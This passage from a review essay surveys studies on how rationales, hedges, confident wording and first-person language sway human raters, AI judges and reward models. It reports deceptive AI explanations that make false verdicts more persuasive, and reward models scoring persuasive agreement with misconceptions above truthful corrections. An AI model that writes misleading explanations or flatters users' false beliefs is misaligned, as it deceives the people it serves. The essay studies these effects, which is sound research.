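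If the explanation is right, it complicates the case for reason attribution, because thinking about why a speaker had chosen those words made these raters trust the answer less. Attributing reasons to a source need not lead raters to favour answers that come with rationales, at least when the answer is obvious and the argument is weak.

Two statistical explanations compete with this one. The ceiling of the scale is not a complete explanation, because it can keep a high rating from rising but doesn't explain why raters would lower it.

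Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. Items selected for their high scores will tend to score lower when measured again, because some of the original scores were high by luck. Palta and colleagues point out that rationales against wrong answers pushed low ratings even lower, which regression would not do. But ratings of correct answers fell in all three conditions, and this argument does not rule out regression there.

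Palta and colleagues describe their 100 questions as a random sample of the 250 in the earlier study, which should prevent the problem. But the correct answers to the sampled Social IQa questions had averaged 4.10, compared with 3.86 for all 125 Social IQa questions. Given how much the ratings varied, a random sample would average that high less than 1% of the time. For CommonsenseQA, the sample averaged 4.35 and the full set 4.23, an unremarkable difference.

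Regression could explain at most the whole of this excess, which would cover 0.24 of the 0.26-point fall on Social IQa but only 0.12 of the 0.44-point fall on CommonsenseQA. Some of the excess is surely real, because some questions have more obvious answers than others. So regression might account for much of the Social IQa result, but not for most of the CommonsenseQA one. A simpler problem is that the ratings without rationales came from a separate round of data collection. If the later raters were a little more cautious overall, all ratings of correct answers would have dropped somewhat. Collecting ratings from a new group of raters who saw no rationale would settle this.

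The word "plausible" may also have had a more direct effect. It labels the scale's midpoint, and GPT-4o was instructed to explain why each answer was plausible. Raters who matched the word in the rationale to the word on the scale would give higher ratings to wrong answers and lower ratings to correct ones, which is the pattern in the table. If GPT-4o had written rationales for why the answers were "very likely", both this explanation and the Gricean one predict that ratings of correct answers would have fallen less or not at all.

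Palta and colleagues also report an "anchoring effect", in which ratings that were higher without a rationale rose less, or fell more, with one. In their regression, each extra point in the initial rating went with a change about half a point lower. This is weak evidence that people cling to their first impressions, because the change is calculated by subtracting the initial rating, so random error in that rating produces a negative relationship. The ratings with and without rationales also came from separate rounds, so nobody measured how one person's rating changed after reading a rationale.

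The length of a rationale made almost no difference. Ten extra words were associated with a change of 0.04 points or less. The rationales about everyday questions were all one or two sentences long, so this does not contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who compared texts of about 9 words with texts of up to 115.

### What AI judges do with the same rationales

Palta and colleagues gave the same questions, rationales and scale to 17 language models, all from early 2025 or earlier, and collected 13,600 ratings. Language models can favour their own writing, so they report results for the eight OpenAI models separately from the nine others. Unlike the human raters, the models also rated the answers without rationales in the same experiment.

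The models reacted more strongly to favourable rationales than people did. On the two sets of questions, OpenAI models raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.88 and 1.03 points, and the other models by 0.82 and 0.92, roughly twice the human shift. One wrong answer said that Quinn, who had just moved house, would next want to "reload his things". GPT-4o's rationale suggested that reloading might mean rearranging the furniture. With this rationale, both groups of models rated the answer a full point higher, while people rated it 1.2 points lower.

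Ratings of correct answers also rose, by 0.25 to 0.42 points. The OpenAI models' average ratings started close to the human ones, leaving about as little room to rise, so their increase confirms that the ceiling does not force ratings down. The models also saw the word "plausible" in both the rationale and the scale, which is some evidence against simple word-matching, although models may not use a rating scale the way people do. The remaining explanations are something specific to human readers, such as the Gricean inference, or the missing control group.

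These results weaken the case for attribution, because the shift in human ratings does not by itself show that raters attribute reasons to a source. If a rationale can raise an AI judge's ratings without being attributed to anyone, it may do the same to people's ratings. A rater might find a conclusion easier to imagine after reading an argument for it.

It does not show the opposite either, because language models learn from text written by people, and often from human preferences, so they may have absorbed the results of a human habit of attribution. They may even represent something about a text's author. Palta and colleagues did not vary what raters believed about the source of the rationale, so their ratings cannot settle the question.

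When human raters saw both rationales, their ratings were close to the average of the two one-sided conditions. Ratings of wrong answers stayed about the same, but ratings of correct answers fell by about 0.7 points, so showing arguments on both sides does not automatically make ratings more accurate.

### Empty and misleading explanations

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an explanation with no content should work as well as a real one, as the copier experiment seemed to show for small favours. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They had 30 people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

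Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the details to calculate calories and how certain it was. Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

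A split as uneven as none against four would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The placebic explanations also had some content. The one about the meals promised users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The group without explanations seems not to have seen that promise. The study suggests that empty explanations may increase trust in an app, but it is weak evidence that they change decisions.

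In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite for decisions. Their participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI prediction. Some also saw a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. This group was less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. A reason gives people something to disagree with, and those who already have an intuition about a song can reject both the reason and the prediction.

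Misleading explanations did change beliefs in a much larger experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,192 people in the United States rated how true 20 statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements were news headlines for some people and trivia for others. After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half the people saw only this label, and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. In both groups, about half the labels were wrong.

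Danry and colleagues estimate that a wrong verdict from the AI raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, they estimate that a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Explanations therefore made the AI's errors more persuasive, but added less than half the effect of the verdict alone. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

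The quality of the argument also mattered for false headlines. Some of the misleading explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after these explanations than after valid ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any stated reason is enough to persuade people. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

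The explanations in this experiment were better than average, because Danry and colleagues generated several for each statement and filtered out the repetitive and irrelevant ones. They also contained factual claims that participants had no obvious way to check. Participants may have been persuaded by false information, such as an invented announcement, rather than by the impression that a reasoning speaker stood behind the verdict. That is still a problem for anyone who uses human judgements as evidence, but it is different from reason attribution.

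*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to adopt a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Rationales in preference labels

None of the people in these experiments was producing training labels. Palta and colleagues came closest, but their paid annotators rated the plausibility of single answers and did not choose between two. Steyvers and colleagues and Danry and colleagues recruited members of the public to judge a model's claims, and the participants in the studies of empty explanations were users of an app or a prediction tool.

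Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied people's votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and from a related benchmark called MT-Bench. They kept only questions that called for mathematical or logical reasoning, 1,367 from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench. They had AI judges score each answer on 12 attributes, then calculated which scores best predicted the votes.

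Correctness, completeness and plausibility ranked near the top. Li and colleagues define plausibility as whether a rationale seems believable "regardless of truth", so the result seems to suggest that voters reward reasons for sounding right, though the scores came mostly from AI judges. Favourable rationales sway these judges even more than they sway people. A judge that accepts a bad argument might score it as both plausible and correct, and the analysis could not then separate the two. The votes were also collected to rank models, not as training labels, and a correlation does not show how people would have voted on the same answer without its rationale.

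*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) includes an analysis of 15,000 comparisons randomly sampled from the data Anthropic collected to train its models to be more helpful. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. All else equal, raters were more likely to choose truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which suggests that one cue might have only a modest effect on a single label in real data.

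The same researchers ran an experiment in which crowd-workers chose between two answers, as raters do. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the misconception as persuasively as possible. To produce the persuasive answer, the researchers had a model write 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

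These crowd-workers had no stake in the misconception, so flattery probably does not explain their errors. They mistook a well-argued falsehood for the truth, as we would expect from the likelihood ratio when both sides can produce convincing reasons and the rater cannot check them. But because both answers contained reasons, the experiment does not show how much the reasons contributed to the errors.

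Measuring that would also have required truthful answers without an explanation. The researchers wrote such answers but tested them only on the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which scored the persuasive falsehood higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the truth higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher in 45% of cases. The two kinds of correction also differed in other ways, because a model wrote the explained ones and people wrote the bare ones. The crowd-workers never saw the bare corrections, so we don't know how often human raters would have chosen a well-argued falsehood over a plain statement of the truth.

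## Hedges and expressions of certainty

An answer's wording can also suggest how sure its source is. A *hedge* expresses doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but in the bedroom". A *strengthener* expresses certainty ("definitely in the bedroom"), and a *plain statement* ("in the bedroom") does neither.

Wording is *calibrated* if answers that contain an expression are right about as often as readers take the expression to imply. If readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, about 70% of the answers a model introduces with "probably" should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a rater who sees a single pair cannot observe it. A model that hedged and turned out to be right may have been suitably cautious, or it may hedge on everything.

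### When a hedge should count against an answer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice exam questions. They used 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express how certain it was. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing.

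With models like these, a rater who can't check the answers should prefer the confident one. Suppose two answers to the same question disagree, one with a strengthener and the other with a hedge, and exactly one is right. If we treat their chances of being right as independent, the odds in favour of the confident answer are (0.53 × 0.68) to (0.47 × 0.32), a probability of about 71%.

This reasoning works only when the answers differ. "In the bedroom" and "I'm not sure, but in the bedroom" are either both right or both wrong, so neither is more likely to be correct. A rater who marks the second down for accuracy has made a mistake, though she may still find the first more useful.

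Whether this reasoning holds also depends on the model. The figures of 53% and 32% pool nine models, and two of the smaller ones hedged more than they expressed certainty, so part of the gap may reflect which model wrote the answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, looked at three models separately. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed certainty. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however certain they sounded, so a rater who penalised their hedges would have been penalising something almost unrelated to accuracy.

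A rater who knows which answers are correct should judge a hedge by whether the answer containing it is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose that in this case a plain right answer should score at least as high as a hedged right answer, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one.

Giving the four cases 3, 2, 1 and 0 points shows the reason for this order. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score is 3*p* for a plain answer and 1 + *p* for a hedged one, so hedging has the higher expected score exactly when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If raters preferred plain wording for wrong answers too, the last two cases would swap places. The expected score would then be 1 + 2*p* for the plain answer and 2*p* for the hedged one, so the plain answer would always score higher on average, however low *p* was.

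### What readers take the wording to mean

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to such wording. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Participants decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after both strengtheners and plain statements, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after hedges. So an answer without a hedge sounded confident to these readers.

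Such heavy reliance on strengtheners may be reasonable. In later versions of the game, players won a point for relying on Marvin when he was right, lost one when he was wrong, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Relying on any answer that was more likely right than wrong therefore raised a player's expected score. A player who knew how accurate the real models were would have relied on every answer with a strengthener, since 53% of those were right, and on none with a hedge, since 32% of those were.

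In those later versions, participants saw Marvin's full answers for 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. When strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong. Participants then made the right decision only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though Marvin's wording was calibrated by then. When the five miscalibrated answers were instead hedged and right, people recovered to 98%. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably raised all of these figures.

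With feedback, people can thus learn how often a system is right when it hedges. A rater usually doesn't know which model wrote an answer or find out later whether it was right, so she has to interpret its hedges as she would a person's.

Readers also interpret an expression of certainty according to who seems to be using it. In *REL-A.I.*, a companion paper, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had the same people play with several agents. Participants relied less on moderately confident expressions such as "I believe it's" when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. Opening with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 3%. These results fit the idea that readers treat wording as evidence of a speaker's state of mind, although a contrast effect, in which "I believe" sounds weak after a run of "I'm certain", would also explain the first result.

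### Assertive text and missed errors

Marvin's players were deciding whether to rely on an answer, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used a task closer to a rater's job. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some texts, a hidden instruction told the model to write either in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or assertively and persuasively. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language, and some texts had no extra instruction.

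Three groups of crowdworkers judged a total of 1,500 texts. The first scored the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, the second marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex the text was. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the authors did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also found more errors in the cautious texts than in the baseline texts, whereas the authors found fewer in the cautious texts.

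Trust in a confident tone would explain both results, but the first could also arise because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. If a crowdworker checks only a few claims per text, she will miss more errors in a text that makes more claims, whatever its tone.

The second result is more informative, because missed errors cannot explain why annotators reported too many errors in cautious text. It might still be a halo effect, in which annotators who thought a cautious text was poor also found more errors in it. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar in another part of the study, where annotators rated texts written for a different prompt as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms.

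Some of the cautious texts were poor answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main comparison of error rates and report that including them would not have changed the conclusions much. But the comparison would still include texts that avoid the question without quite refusing, and raters would be right to give those low scores.

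Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores. Raters may like assertive text, but a good answer may also sound more assertive because it contains more information. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell the direction of the effect. Complexity also correlated with quality, at 0.53, and annotators tended to rate simple texts as less assertive.

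A cleaner design changes only the words that express certainty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigns each text a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not the text contains an error. It sets the tone by swapping in words such as "perhaps" or "definitely", and checks that the swaps don't change features such as length. This rules out the possibility that ratings differ because a model wrote worse answers when told to sound unsure.

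### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues then looked for a similar tendency in the preference labels of four public datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and the fourth was a set of synthetic instructions.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
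| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters chose texts with a hedge about 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, Zhou and colleagues found that hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Plain texts won slightly more often than strengthened ones. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favor of certainty.

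The effect is modest, and hedges were rare, appearing in fewer than one pair in ten.

It is also unclear whether the tilt is a bias or a reasonable response to weaker answers, because nobody checked whether the hedged texts were worse. Suppose they differed in accuracy as much as the exam answers did. A rater who picked the right answer whenever exactly one was right, and otherwise chose at random, would then prefer a strengthened answer to a hedged one about 60% of the time. The tilt in the data is smaller, so a gap in accuracy of that size could explain it. But many of the texts were summaries or conversations, where the gap may be much smaller or absent, so the comparison doesn't rule out bias.

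The reward model gives clearer evidence, though about a model rather than people. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies that used 30 common phrasings to answer questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges -1.86. Quality cannot explain these differences, because only the phrasing varied.

Reward models of this type usually convert a difference in scores, *d*, into the probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer, using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(-*d*)). A plain statement scores 5.89 higher than a hedge, which corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer it. Real pairs differ in many ways besides hedging, so we can't compare this figure directly with the small tilt in the labels. But the reward model penalizes hedges severely, and nothing in its training data indicated that raters felt so strongly.

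Hosking and colleagues found higher scores for assertive text and Zhou and colleagues found no preference for strengtheners, but "assertive" means different things in the two papers. In Hosking's experiment, the assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious instruction produced the worst-rated texts of all. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from a penalty for sounding unsure. Marvin's players already took plain statements as confident, so adding certainty would gain little. An assertive tone may still make raters check less carefully, even if they don't like the text any better.

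### Reliance across languages

All of this research was in English, and speakers of other languages hedge to different degrees. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages, with examples in the prompt of how to express certainty or doubt. GPT-4o's answers largely matched the norms of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty or doubt were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were strengtheners.

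They then tested reliance in four of the languages, leaving out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people played a version of the Marvin game in both that language and English. Comparing the same person in two languages rules out explanations such as Japanese speakers being more trusting in general.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
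|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strengthened answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the product "overreliance risk", the chance that someone will rely on a strengthened answer that is wrong. This risk is highest in Japanese, but it applies only to answers that contain a strengthener. These are less common in Japanese, so the difference between languages would be smaller if measured across all answers.

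The more relevant result for raters is that people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. This could be sensible, because if speakers of a language hedge most of what they say, including things they are sure of, a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Raters working in Japanese might therefore penalise hedges less than raters working in English, and a dataset that pools them would then mix different standards. No one has tested this on preference labels.

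### Whether newer models' hedges carry information

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether hedges track a model's confidence, using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, Liu and Cohan had the model answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers were consistent with that sentence. For each expression, they averaged these estimates over all the sentences in which the model used it.

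This is a lower bar than ordinary calibration. A model that consistently used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident would pass, even though people don't use the word that way. Most models did fairly well within one dataset. A model's average confidence when using an expression in training questions predicted its confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

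The order of the expressions looked more stable. If a model was more confident with "likely" than with "perhaps" on one dataset, it usually was on others too. But much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without that category, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for one small model.

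A rater can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges at all, but much less from whether it chooses "perhaps" or "likely". Confidence here means only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would count as fully confident.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined how readers respond to good and bad hedges. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read the exchange and decided whether to accept each move or step in, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to explain. About 36% of the moves were correct. A fifth of the participants could see the AI's board, and the others saw one of four kinds of message.

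| Message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

In the third group, researchers who knew the right answers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. With these hedges, participants judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. In the fourth group, hedges appeared wherever GPT-4.1's own estimates showed high uncertainty, as they might in a real product. With 36% of moves correct, people in this group would have judged correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 56% for a description alone and 67% with the researchers' hedges. The difference between 54% and 56% is too small to be meaningful.

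The model's own hedges failed because they carried almost no information. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Participants had no way of knowing this, and when a hedge fell on a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. This is the clearest evidence that people mark down hedged answers even when the hedge should count for very little, although these participants were deciding whether to accept a move, not comparing two answers.

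Such hedges are still uncommon. In the same puzzle, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 offered a general hedge less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 asked the most questions, but when it saw the board as an image, it asked for clarification after only 17% of instructions.

### AI judges and reward models

AI judges penalise hedges too, and the evidence about them is better controlled. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges and strengtheners to answers without changing their content. One part has 823 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the correct answer.

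| AI judge | Both plain | Correct one hedged | Correct one strengthened | Wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 96.2 |

Every judge preferred plain answers to strengthened ones and strengthened answers to hedged ones, the same order as in the OpenAssistant reward model. The judges that were best at the task changed their verdicts least. This is consistent with judges using hedges as evidence only when they could not identify the correct answer, as a rational rater would.

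Another part of the benchmark shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. The judge saw a single answer next to a reference answer and had only to decide whether the two agreed, so it could check correctness without relying on the hedge. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge might have treated those as a failure to answer. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than of the plain ones.

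People given the same task did not penalise hedges. Nine annotators judged 100 of the answers, three for each type of wording, and were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. This is the best null result on human judges, but the study is small and, by a rough calculation, could have missed an effect of about five percentage points. The annotators could also see the correct answer and judged only correctness. The result suggests that people can ignore a hedge when they can check the answer and know what to judge, but it doesn't show what raters do when they can't check.

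It also means that AI judges do not simply copy human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for vagueness, which, like hedging, commits the writer to less. Reward models and AI judges differed from human preferences on vague answers more than half the time.

More recent reward models still penalize hedges. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", which also adds the first person. All five models scored a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge, the reverse of the order Fein and colleagues recommend. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

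Fein and colleagues removed much of this penalty without retraining the models. They averaged a model's internal representations of hedged answers and of plain versions of the same answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. After the change, each model still scored plain wording higher on questions where it could already tell the right answer from the wrong one, but scored hedged wording higher where it could not. The reward models therefore already contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but their general penalty on hedges had masked it.

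## First-person language

Many of the hedges in these experiments, such as "I'm not sure, but", contain the word "I", so some of their effect may come from the pronoun. "I'm not sure, but in the bedroom" and "It's not clear, but in the bedroom" express about the same amount of doubt, but the first attributes it to the speaker, while the second could be a remark about the question.

One hypothesis is that readers give claims and doubts more weight when they are expressed in the first person than when they are expressed impersonally. If so, "I'm certain it's the bedroom" should persuade people more than "It's certainly the bedroom", and "I'm not sure" should dissuade them more than "It's not clear".

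Some earlier research points this way. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of turn-based conversations in which reassurance and personal pronouns increased trust. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that hedges like "I feel like" persuade people more than hedges like "It feels like". This finding fits with the hypothesis's seemingly opposite prediction for "I'm not sure" if "I feel like" mainly conveys an opinion, "I'm not sure" mainly conveys a doubt, and "I" strengthens both. But researchers have to decide in advance which phrases convey opinion and which convey doubt, or the hypothesis could explain any result.

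### An experiment with two kinds of hedge

Kim and colleagues had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. One of the three groups, the control, saw only answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but"). Everyone could search the internet.

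| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Rated human-likeness (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | |

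The group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the control group on the first four measures, while the group with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any of them. The impersonal hedges may still have had a similar but slightly weaker effect, so this does not show that the pronoun made the difference. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, they found a significant difference only in willingness to use the system. The gap of 2.8 points in agreement could easily be due to chance.

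The hedges differed in more than the pronoun. Some first-person hedges continued with "I would guess", while all the impersonal ones continued with "it seems like". "I would guess" sounds less certain, so the first-person hedges may have had more effect partly because they expressed more doubt.

Results for individual answers are less favourable to the hypothesis. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of answers without a hedge and 70.9% of those with one. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Confidence in the AI's answer fell slightly more after a first-person hedge, but agreement fell more after an impersonal one.

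A possible explanation is that first-person doubt makes people warier of all the system's answers, including those without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group. The control group, which never saw a hedge, answered correctly 33.0% of the time when the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the first-person and impersonal groups was significant, and they describe the breakdown by correctness as exploratory.

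The participants' own explanations fit this account. Kim and colleagues asked both hedged groups when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information (51.5% against 41.3%), though this smaller gap could be due to chance. A reader who attributes the doubt to the system's limitations, rather than to a hard question, has a reason to distrust its next answer too.

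However, the first-person hedges did not raise ratings of how human the system seemed. If "I" works by presenting a speaker, we might expect those ratings to rise. Kim and colleagues point out that people can respond socially to machines without being aware of it, so a questionnaire could miss this response. That would explain the null result, but it is not evidence that people responded this way.

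The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the system was wrong. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. They helped because people relied too much on a system that was wrong half the time. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. With effects of that size, random first-person hedges would lower overall accuracy for any system that is right more than about 74% of the time.

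Kim and colleagues warn that first-person language might strengthen unjustified confidence just as it strengthens doubt, but they did not test this. For preference labels, the possible effect on confidence is more worrying than the effect on doubt, because a confident wrong answer could win a comparison.

### Human-like answers in preference data

A separate question is whether people like answers that sound as if a person wrote them. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, introduced a metric called HumT, which compares how likely a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said":

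HumT = log (probability with "he said" or "she said" ÷ probability with "it said")

HumT uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the probabilities for the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say hello more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative one. Four students who knew the project judged whether a sample of texts sounded human, and their judgements broadly matched the scores. Pronouns, especially "I", and warm language were among the features that most distinguished high-scoring texts from low-scoring ones. Answers that use "I" a lot therefore tend to score high, although HumT measures more than the use of "I".

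Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like the answers were in five sets of preference data, and in each set the preferred answers were less human-like on average. Three of the sets record people's choices between model outputs: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, collected from hired raters to train its models; votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena; and PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from more than 20 models. The other two tell us less about how people react when a model uses "I", because the Stanford Human Preferences set consists of Reddit comments written by people and the labels in UltraFeedback come from an AI judge.

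The gap was largest in PRISM, but even there it was only 4%. On average, rejected answers were about 1.08 times as likely after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said", and preferred answers about 1.04 times. These averages don't show how often raters preferred the less human-like answer.

The pattern held for nearly every topic. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were less human-like in nine of ten topics, and the difference was not significant in the tenth, mathematics. When PRISM participants sent a greeting, they slightly favoured more human-like replies, but not significantly. Participants' race, gender, age and familiarity with language models made no significant difference.

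To find out why people might prefer less human-like answers, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 to give them. Their method, which they call DumT, used Direct Preference Optimization on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. They then had 492 people in the United States compare DumT's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where DumT's answer was clearly less human-like. The majority preferred DumT on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that was not significant.

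Some participants who chose DumT's answers called them "less wordy" or "more to the point", reasons that have little to do with whether the text seems to have a speaker. Others objected to the speaker, including one who disliked an AI implying that it was sorry "since they do not feel things". That participant understood the apology as a claim about feelings and rejected it, so a reader can notice a speaker in the text without believing it. Participants who preferred the original model tended to call it friendly or engaging.

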